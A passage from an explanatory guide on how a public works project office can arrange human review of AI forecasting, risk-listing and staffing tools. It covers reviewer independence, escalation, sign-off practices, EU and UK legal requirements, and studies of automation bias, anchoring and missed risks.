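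The layers describe roles, and one person may have several. The analyst reviews forecasts one at a time and supplies the records that the head of the PMO checks for patterns. In a smaller office, the same person might review the forecasts and look for patterns, provided someone else could check the conclusions.

### Knowledge against independence

The culvert's project manager may know things the tool does not, such as that the contractor has already agreed a price for the concrete or that last week's survey found rock under the road. The manager also has reason to dislike a forecast of £4.6 million, since accepting it means explaining the increase to the sponsor and perhaps losing the next stage's funding. A manager who wants a comfortable reserve may have the opposite bias and accept a high forecast without much scrutiny.

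Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in hiring. A manager who must both invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness by the AI may have to choose between these duties if the only remedy is to invite people who look less suitable. They give this as an illustration and do not measure how often such conflicts change a decision.

The formula for the value of a review can show what independence might be worth. In the funding gate example, with the same error rate and costs as before, suppose the project manager would catch 60% of the wrong forecasts and the analyst 50%. Suppose also that the project manager would reject 20% of the correct forecasts, mostly because they are bad news, and the analyst 5%.

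| | Project manager | PMO analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching errors | £6,000 | £5,000 |
| Lost to wrong overrides | £3,800 | £950 |
| Cost of the review | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Value of the review | £700 | £2,550 |

The analyst's review is worth more, although the analyst catches fewer errors. Since 95% of the forecasts are correct, a reviewer who often rejects correct ones soon does a lot of harm. The project manager would be the better choice if their false-override rate were below about 10%. These rates are invented, and an office would have to measure its own.

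The office can involve both people by having one supply facts and the other decide. The project manager writes down what the tool has missed and attaches evidence that an outsider can check, such as the survey or the signed price. A general objection, such as "the tool doesn't understand this site", would not be enough. The analyst then decides whether the evidence justifies a different figure.

Asking for a written explanation can distort the decision. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may accept an output even when they think it is wrong. For the ten top-tier recommendations, the office can avoid this by asking reviewers for a short reason both when they accept a figure and when they change it.

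A project manager from another drainage scheme, who understands the work and has no responsibility for this project's budget, might also review the culvert forecast. However, the two projects may compete for the same money, or the two managers may go easy on each other because they expect to swap roles next month. Salgado-Criado reports that operators and overseers can alternate roles to understand each other's responsibilities, but his interviews did not test whether this makes their judgements more independent.

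### One reviewer, two reviewers or escalation

Having a single reviewer takes little staff time and makes it clear who is supposed to check the forecast, but nobody else is likely to notice what that person misses.

A second reviewer catches more wrong forecasts but can also change more correct ones, so adding one may be worthwhile only when errors are expensive. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of wrong forecasts will together catch 84% if their mistakes are unrelated. If either can change a forecast, they will also wrongly change 9.75% of the correct ones, compared with 5% for one reviewer. At the funding gate, the second reviewer would save another £2,400 in errors, but would add £902.50 in wrong overrides and cost another £1,500, leaving the office £2.50 worse off than with one reviewer. If an error would cost £1 million, the second reviewer would leave the office about £9,600 better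 off.

The calculation also assumes that neither person checks less carefully because the other is there. If each reviewer's detection rate fell to 50%, the pair would catch 75% of the errors, and adding the second reviewer would leave the office about £900 worse off. Such a fall could result from diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else could.

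Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this in their hiring case when they documented the roles and decision thresholds of two formally designated overseers. Under the written arrangements, both the technician and the compliance officer may stop the scoring module, and everyone is instructed to use their own discretion, so each could reasonably wait for the other to act. Gaube and colleagues did not observe anyone neglecting the work, so their case does not establish how large the effect is.

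Two reviewers should therefore answer different questions. For the culvert, the analyst could check whether similar past projects support the forecast, while an outside estimator checks the quantities and ground conditions. Each would sign only for what they checked. If both sign for "the forecast", the signatures won't show who examined the ground conditions.

The managers Salgado-Criado interviewed often preferred groups to monitor a system's overall behaviour and individuals to check particular decisions. The public works office could do the same, with a monthly meeting to look for trends across the 40 projects and one named reviewer for each forecast.

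With escalation, each case has one reviewer, who brings in someone more senior only if the case is difficult. This takes less staff time than double review, but it fails when the first reviewer doesn't realise that a case is difficult. The office can reduce this problem with fixed triggers. A forecast would go to the sponsor if it changes the amount requested at a gate, if the project manager disputes the analyst's decision, or if the analyst cannot tell what the figure is based on.

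The sponsor should see both figures and the reasons for each, and have a deadline for deciding. If the deadline passes, the disputed forecast should stay out of the business case, so that a project manager can't win the argument by waiting. One reviewer with escalation is the sensible default for this office, and a second is worth adding for the few contracts where a mistake could cost much more than £200,000.

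### Who signs off AI-assisted work

After a US federal court issued an AI-drafted order containing errors in 2025, Judge Wingate told Senator Chuck Grassley that he had introduced a new sign-off procedure. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it reaches the judge. The clerks also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft.

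Because the rule covers all drafts, it works even if a clerk doesn't admit to using AI. The second clerk can also check the draft against the attached cases. The PMO could similarly attach the list of comparable projects to each forecast. The Senate Judiciary Committee reports that another judge, Neals, also introduced several levels of review and prohibited law clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders. Neither judge's account includes figures on whether errors fell.

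Amazon is a better-known example, but accounts of its policy conflict. In March 2026, The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon now required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and, in a public statement, called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It acknowledged one incident in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

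Internal documents do suggest tighter controls of some kind. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a note in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail business. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for each change. If those rules applied to all changes, AI-assisted or not, both the documents and Amazon's denial could be accurate. The senior-approval rule remains unconfirmed.

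Amazon has confirmed a different change, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which it introduced after a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. It blamed the disruption on misconfigured permissions and denied that AI was the cause. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for AI agents. The rule as described could allow two inexperienced engineers to approve each other's requests.

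### What a sponsor can fairly answer for

Naming a reviewer also gives an organisation somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes situations in which responsibility falls on a person who had limited control over an automated system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

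One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error.

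Elish objects that blaming the operators alone overlooks the people who designed the control room, managed the plant and regulated the industry, though she does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. A PMO analyst could be in a similar position. If the office allows 12 minutes for a check that needs two and a half hours, then disciplines the analyst for missing an error, it punishes the person with the least control over the arrangement.

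Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Several people can be responsible for the same risk. Their intentions don't matter, so a reviewer who could have corrected a forecast but didn't care to is still responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those with one. This is evidence about how overseers see themselves, but an employer or a court may see them differently.

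A sponsor must explain an overrun and deal with it, whoever caused it, but is not always to blame. It is fair to blame the sponsor for approving a business case without asking who had checked the forecast, ignoring the analyst's objection, or refusing to allow time for a proper check. The sponsor should not be blamed for a fault in the supplier's model that a competent reviewer could not have found, but not knowing is a weak excuse if the sponsor could have found out by asking the PMO one question.

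We cannot tell who did a poor job from the final cost alone, because even perfectly calibrated P80 forecasts are too low one time in five. Salgado-Criado advises against judging overseers purely by results, since they do not control everything that affects the outcome. The reviewer's record is better evidence, provided it includes what the reviewer could not check. If the analyst writes that nobody has surveyed the ground beneath the culvert, and the sponsor requests the money without a survey, the sponsor has knowingly accepted that risk.

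## When the law requires human oversight of project tools

So far, the public works office has decided for itself which recommendations to check and who should check them. For some tools, the law determines part of this. The rules depend mainly on whether a tool's output affects individual people, not on how much money is at stake. They may therefore cover a proposal to replace the culvert's site engineer but not a £600,000 rise in the culvert forecast.

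### Project tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas that normally make a stand-alone tool high-risk. Point 4, on employment, covers tools for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, tools that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and tools that monitor or evaluate people at work.

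A tool that forecasts a bridge's cost is usually outside the list because it evaluates a project rather than a person. The table applies the reasoning in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to this and other project tools. The Commission may still change the draft.

| Project tool | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
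| Forecasts a bridge's cost or finish date | Not high-risk | Evaluates no individual |
| Assigns inspections to whoever is available, nearby and licensed | Not high-risk | Uses neutral criteria tied to the job |
| Assigns engineers by punctuality, response time or past ratings | High-risk | Allocates tasks by individual behaviour |
| Sends managers a productivity score for each team member | High-risk | Evaluates performance, even if pay stays the same |
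| Warns an engineer privately that a drawing is going to the wrong supplier | Not high-risk | Helps the worker and alerts nobody else |
| Compiles attendance records that staff entered, without scores or flags | Listed but exempt | Only prepares material for a manager's own assessment |

Tools that flag late tasks can come close to being high-risk because each task is assigned to someone. The Commission places a courier company's parcel-tracking tool outside the rules, provided it alerts only the employee in charge and the company doesn't also use it to assess performance. By the same reasoning, a scheduling tool could flag a late drainage survey and stay outside the rules, but if it also ranked the slowest surveyors for their manager, it would probably be high-risk.

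An office can also end up with a high-risk tool without buying anything new. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a tool's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of the tool's provider. This could happen to an office that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank its engineers by reliability.

The European Commission considers only a tool's intended purpose, so a tool stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision. A provider can claim an exemption if the tool performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A specific recommendation about a case does not count as preparation. No exemption applies if the tool profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance. A tool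 that ranks engineers by their behaviour is therefore high-risk even if a manager reviews the ranking carefully.

The draft treats some everyday management decisions, such as allocating office space, as too minor to affect the terms of someone's employment. This does not exempt task allocation based on behaviour, which Annex III lists separately. The Commission reasons that complex or visible assignments can lead to promotion, while people who get only routine work may miss that chance.

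### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the tool or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it.

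Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, except that Article 26 does not mention the reviewer's intentions. A project manager who wanted to get rid of a colleague could meet all four requirements, so an office that wants independent reviewers has to require independence itself.

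The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk tool at work.

Article 4 covers AI systems of every kind, so it applies to the bridge forecast too. It concerns AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff, but since July 2026 it has required them only to take measures that support it.

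### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for tools on the Annex III list. Some project guidance, including APM's *AI safety in projects*, still gives the old date.

Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management. A supplier that advertises "AI Act compliant" human oversight cannot yet cite a finished harmonised standard for human oversight.

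Tools already on the market in December 2027 come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The 2030 date appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market, although the law firm Cooley lists it as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems generally. A public works office that buys a new staffing tool in 2028 should not rely on that date.

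### Solely automated decisions in EU and UK law

Data protection law already applies to these tools. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a manager really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, but the tool stays on the AI Act's list.

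The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator, which describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations have more freedom to make such decisions, but if the effects are significant, they must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

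Meaningful human involvement is more precisely a test of whether the safeguards apply than a statutory duty, as APM calls it. A UK office may let a tool make a significant decision alone if it provides the safeguards and meets the other data protection rules. The office breaks the rules if a manager approves everything unread and it provides no safeguards because it believes a person decided. APM is right that a signature alone will not help in that case.

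The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its latest guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises what is expected of employers, which is to have a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so an office can't assume that common practice is good enough.

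### One staffing decision under both systems

Suppose the tool recommends replacing the culvert's site engineer with a colleague from a road scheme. It scores engineers on how often their tasks run late, how quickly they answer messages, and how past managers rated them. The role carries an allowance of £4,000 a year and counts towards promotion. The project manager can accept or reject the recommendation.

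If a similar office in Dublin used this tool, EU law would apply. The tool would be high-risk because it allocates work by individual behaviour, and it would not qualify for an exemption because it profiles the engineers. Once the high-risk duties took effect, the supplier would have to design the tool so that people could oversee it, and the office would have to assign a suitable overseer. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so the office would also need to know whether the manager or the tool had really made the decision.

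For the UK office, Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* gives three tests: the system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated. This decision concerns a person, and the lost allowance and weaker promotion prospects probably make it significant. A one-week swap with no effect on pay probably would not be. Whether the decision is solely automated depends on what the manager did, so the office needs a record of the manager's actions.

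| | Record of a signature | Record of a real review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "Approved, 12 May" | Reviewed on 12 May, a week before the move would take effect |
| Authority | Manager's name | Manager could reject the move without anyone's permission |
| Evidence | "AI recommendation considered" | The score and its inputs, the task log, and notes of a conversation with the engineer |
| Reasons | None | Four of the six late tasks were waiting for a permit from the water company, which the score ignored |
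| Result | Engineer replaced | Engineer stays |
| Notice | None | Engineer received the score, the reasons and instructions for contesting the decision |

The review would have been just as real if the manager had accepted the recommendation for good reasons. The permit detail is useful evidence because the manager could have found it only by looking into the case. A manager could still write convincing reasons afterwards, so the software should automatically save the tool's original output and the time of each step.

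A single good record doesn't show what usually happens. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a ride-hailing platform with formal human oversight, where appeals rarely change a driver's pay and the algorithm sets it in practice. Similarly, if a manager approved 50 staffing proposals in ten minutes, a careful note on one of them would be little evidence of how carefully the manager reviewed the other 49.

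### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Both legal systems assume that a person with enough skill and authority can catch a tool's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that this assumption is usually wrong. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, 20 of which restrict solely automated decisions. He concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them.

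A further part of the argument is that a rule requiring oversight can do harm when officials wrongly believe that oversight works. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool on the grounds that a person will check it. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Elish described a similar problem at Three Mile Island, but here the oversight policy itself helps to shift the blame.

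Green's objection applies more strongly to data protection law than to the AI Act. Under Article 22 and the UK test, adding a real human decision-maker takes a decision outside the special rules, even if the tool is bad and the person is poor at spotting its errors. Under the AI Act, the tool remains high-risk, and its provider must also meet other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management. But the Act does not require an office to prove, before using a tool, that its own reviewers catch mistakes.

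Green proposes requiring such proof. An agency would first explain in writing why the tool suits the decision, with evidence that people using it make better decisions and that the planned oversight works. If the evidence was insufficient, the agency would not use the tool for that decision. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could start using the tool only after receiving approval. Green calls this institutional oversight. He does not want agencies to respond to the failures of human review by letting algorithms decide alone.

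Green wrote about government decisions such as bail, child protection and welfare, where nobody may ever learn whether a rejected option would have turned out better. Some project recommendations are easier to check. An analyst can compare the price of concrete with a signed contract, and a manager can ask an engineer why a task was late. Green's general conclusion may be too pessimistic for these checks, but it fits a reviewer who receives a reliability score and cannot test it.

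Public approval would be excessive for a tool that reorders task lists. For a staffing tool that affects pay and promotion, a public works office could reasonably publish its evidence and consult staff before using it. But a small office would struggle to produce strong evidence. If it planted ten errors in a trial and the reviewer caught six, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. A supplier or a group of similar offices could run a larger trial, provided the reviewers had the same time and information as at work.

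### When oversight can work

The main reply to Green is that oversight often fails because organisations set it up badly, and that they can correct this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch series, accepts much of his diagnosis. It lists twelve mistaken assumptions about the technology, the people and how they work together.

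Two assumptions about the technology are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Both would fail if a forecasting tool trained on road repairs were used on a tunnel and produced a confident figure without any warning.

Seven concern how people and systems interact:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
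- A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
- The reviewer has the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better together.
- The reviewer has a suitable way to override the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.

The other three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. These overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set.

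TechDispatch recommends enough time for review, fair working conditions, training, a clear interface, and reviewers with suitable expertise and motives. It also recommends explainable decisions, although it lists faith in explanations among the mistakes. The two are compatible if explanations help only reviewers who have the time and knowledge to test them. Further checks include audits, sampling and feedback from the people affected. For example, the culvert's site engineer may be the first to notice that the tool counts permit delays against her.

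These measures are plausible, but a list of conditions for good oversight does not prove that meeting them is enough. *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) tests the effect of oversight more directly, in a controlled economic experiment that compares management by a person, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm with human oversight. It covers how digital labour platforms allocate tasks and evaluate workers, which resembles the staffing case more than the cost forecasts. Preliminary findings indicate that adding human oversight to algorithmic management can improve both decisions and workers' trust.

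If the result on decisions holds up, it would count against the view that human oversight is generally useless. The result on trust supports oversight only if decisions also improve, because staff who know that a manager reviews the tool's proposals may trust the tool more even when the manager catches no errors. Green warns about this false sense of security.

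## How a reviewer examines one recommendation

A reviewer with enough time and authority still needs to know how to use them. Suppose the AI tool has read the culvert project's documents and listed eight risks for the next gate review, and the PMO analyst has two and a half hours to check the list. If the analyst only reads it, every entry may seem reasonable, and nobody will notice that the list omits a gas main under the road. In the procedure below, the reviewer therefore does more than read the list.

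| Step | What the analyst does with the risk list | Failure the step guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement | Studies the site plan for 20 minutes and notes the main risks before opening the AI's list | Starting from the tool's answer and staying close to it |
| See the recommendation and its evidence | Traces each entry to the document it came from | Accepting a plausible entry that is wrong, or dismissing an unwelcome one that is right |
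| Look for omissions | Compares the list with the notes and with documents the tool did not read | Treating the list as complete |
| Decide | Keeps, changes or removes each entry and adds missing ones | Approving the whole list because most of it is sound |
| Write the reason | Adds a line to each decision | Decisions that nobody can check later |
| Escalate | Refers what the documents cannot settle | Guessing |

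Nobody has tested the whole procedure on projects. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 medical review, recommends similar habits for doctors, including an independent first assessment and a structured search for contradictions. Evidence for the separate steps varies in strength and comes mostly from medicine and online experiments.

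### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A reviewer can rely on an AI's suggestions too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Under-reliance means ignoring or rejecting a correct suggestion. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling of trust, and that people may also rely on a system to save time. An analyst who distrusts the tool may therefore still approve its output when short of time.

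Most of the recent measurements come from studies of doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. The half who received advice with planted errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The errors lowered scores despite this training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training helped.

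Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

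The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, changed their minds less often. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, they adopted advice that contradicted their own first estimate. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These counts depend on how often the advice was wrong, so they don't show that such a tool would do more harm than good in a hospital.

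Under-reliance is harder to identify. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, and others may not have known how to ask for it.

### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on AI that predates today's language models. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

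Two tasks from one of these experiments suggest why. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its suggestions. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

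The update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, and AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data. The pattern is the same: people working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also measured the AI alone, so the loss rests on much less evidence than the gain. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments.

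If the culvert work were divided, the tool would compile risks from the documents while the analyst concentrated on what the documents do not contain. A reviewer who has no information that the tool lacks may well make its output worse.

### Recording a judgement first

Before opening the AI's list, the analyst writes down five risks, including "pipes and cables under the road". The analyst does this to avoid anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

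In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 people information about four products. Some read an AI summary before customers' reviews, and others read the reviews first. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants found the reviews more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. A reviewer's assurance that the AI didn't influence them is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

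Studies of experts have less clear results than the studies of shoppers. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested two ways of combining AI advice with the judgement of 19 veterinary radiologists. The AI outperformed the radiologists, but they improved only marginally with its help because anchoring led them to rely on wrong advice. Both ways took about the same time.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, assigned 70 US doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it second and 85% when they consulted it first, though the difference between the last two could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 percentage points better. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so doctors who moved towards its answers probably improved their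 own. An analyst can expect less benefit from moving towards a tool's answer when the tool lacks facts about the site.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. When doctors pasted in their own diagnoses, the system was supposed to analyse the case independently first, but its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. The analyst should keep the notes out of the tool, because its agreement would otherwise be little evidence that they are right.

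Writing down an answer can also make a reviewer stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had given a different answer from the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. This link held after controlling for whether the AI was right, so confident people may resist good advice as well as bad. Brief notes are safer than a finished risk list that the analyst will want to defend. Writing down an answer is most useful when the reviewer has information the tool lacks.

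### Checking the evidence behind each entry

Next, the analyst traces the AI's eight entries to their sources. One entry is a delay because of newts, but the survey it cites covers a different stream, so the analyst removes it. Another is flooding during construction. The analyst keeps this one because its source is a revised programme that has moved the work to November. Before checking, the analyst was inclined to dismiss it because the office normally replaces culverts in summer.

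Many tools also write an explanation for each recommendation, and these can persuade people whether or not the recommendation is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a bird-identification experiment in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Explanations also do not reliably expose bad advice. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

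In the study closest to project staffing, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations, but these did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's advice or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that their attention moved to the explanation and away from the shift plan they were deciding on.

The two meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. In 2026, they found that gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. Newer models may give better explanations, or those experiments may have differed in other ways.

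For a risk list, a link to the exact passage in the survey is probably more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, because the analyst can check it without trusting the tool. None of these studies tested such links. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so making verification easier should reduce that deference.

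### Looking for what the list omits

The analyst's notes include pipes and cables, but the AI's list does not. According to its log, the tool read 31 of the project's 34 documents. One of the three it did not read is a scanned utility drawing that shows a gas main crossing the culvert.

A reviewer cannot tell from a list alone what is missing from it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI-drafted legal documents, argues that a reviewer can check a false citation against the record but can find a missing one only by redoing the work. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

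*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted omissions and factual errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Physicians know what such a message should contain, but a PMO analyst may not know what lies under a particular road, so omissions in a risk list could still be harder to catch than factual errors.

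### The sprint-planning experiment

The most direct project evidence on missing risks comes from the experiment by Caraeni and colleagues at Vierra Digital, an agency with 35 to 50 staff. Three teams of six each built the same landing page in three sprints, or fixed work periods. One team carried out a plan written entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. Another planned without AI. The third, combined team received the model's task list, forecast and risk log, checked the estimates, and held a compulsory session to identify risks and write down assumptions. During the second sprint, the client asked every team to replace an animation library with custom-built software.

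| | AI-only | Human-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Risks documented in advance | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Rework rate | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Recovery from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

Caraeni and colleagues define the risk capture rate as the number of documented risks divided by the number that materialised. The AI's plan contained none of the novel risks that depended on this client's circumstances. It also missed a clash between two software components, which took 7.2 hours to fix and caused 65% of that team's rework. The human-only team had foreseen the clash and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it. The combined team found a problem in the client's old template that neither other team had listed. The client, who did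 not know which team had made which page, preferred the combined team's.

These results fit the idea that people should look for risks the AI has missed, but they cannot establish it. With one team per method, the combined team may simply have been better at the job. Three sprints by the same six people are not three independent tests, so the reported significance tests add little evidence. Caraeni and colleagues also designed the combined method after analysing the other two teams' results, so they already knew which problems this web page had caused, which may have influenced the instructions for the risk session.

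The capture rates (4 of 11, 11 of 14 and 13 of 15) are hard to compare because each has a different denominator. If 15 risks had materialised for every team, the rates would be 27%, 73% and 87%, in the same order, but only two documented risks separate the human-only and combined teams. As defined, the rate also counts every documented risk, so a team could raise it by listing risks that never materialised. The breakdown by type of risk contains an error, because it gives the combined team 100% in all four categories but 86.7% overall.

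The combined method cost only 1% more in total than the AI-only method, but this depends on charging planning time at one person's rate of $47 an hour. If all six people attended the 1.8 hours of planning, its cost rises from $85 to $508 and the difference becomes 11%. The totals also appear to count rework twice, once in the hours worked and again as a separate item. By this calculation, the extra planning did not pay for itself on a small web page, though it easily could on a project where missing a risk could mean hitting a gas main.

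The experiment gives some support for requiring reviewers to search for missing risks. It does not support having them record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, because the combined team saw the AI's risk log before its own discussion.

### Deciding, giving reasons and escalating

The analyst decides on each entry separately, keeping seven, removing the newt survey and adding the gas main. If the analyst had approved the list as a whole, the wrong survey would have stayed on it.

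The reviewer writes a short reason, such as "survey covers a different stream" or "work now starts in November", for each decision, including a decision to keep an entry. A reviewer who has to write a reason may notice that they don't have one. Older research on automation offers some evidence that people show less automation bias when they must answer for the accuracy of their decisions, but writing a short reason may not have the same effect.

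The utility drawing does not show how deep the gas main lies, so the analyst cannot tell whether the contractor must move it. The analyst marks the entry as unresolved and refers it to the sponsor, who can order a survey before the gate review. If the form offered only "accept" and "reject", the analyst would have to guess.

### Overseers who redo the AI's work

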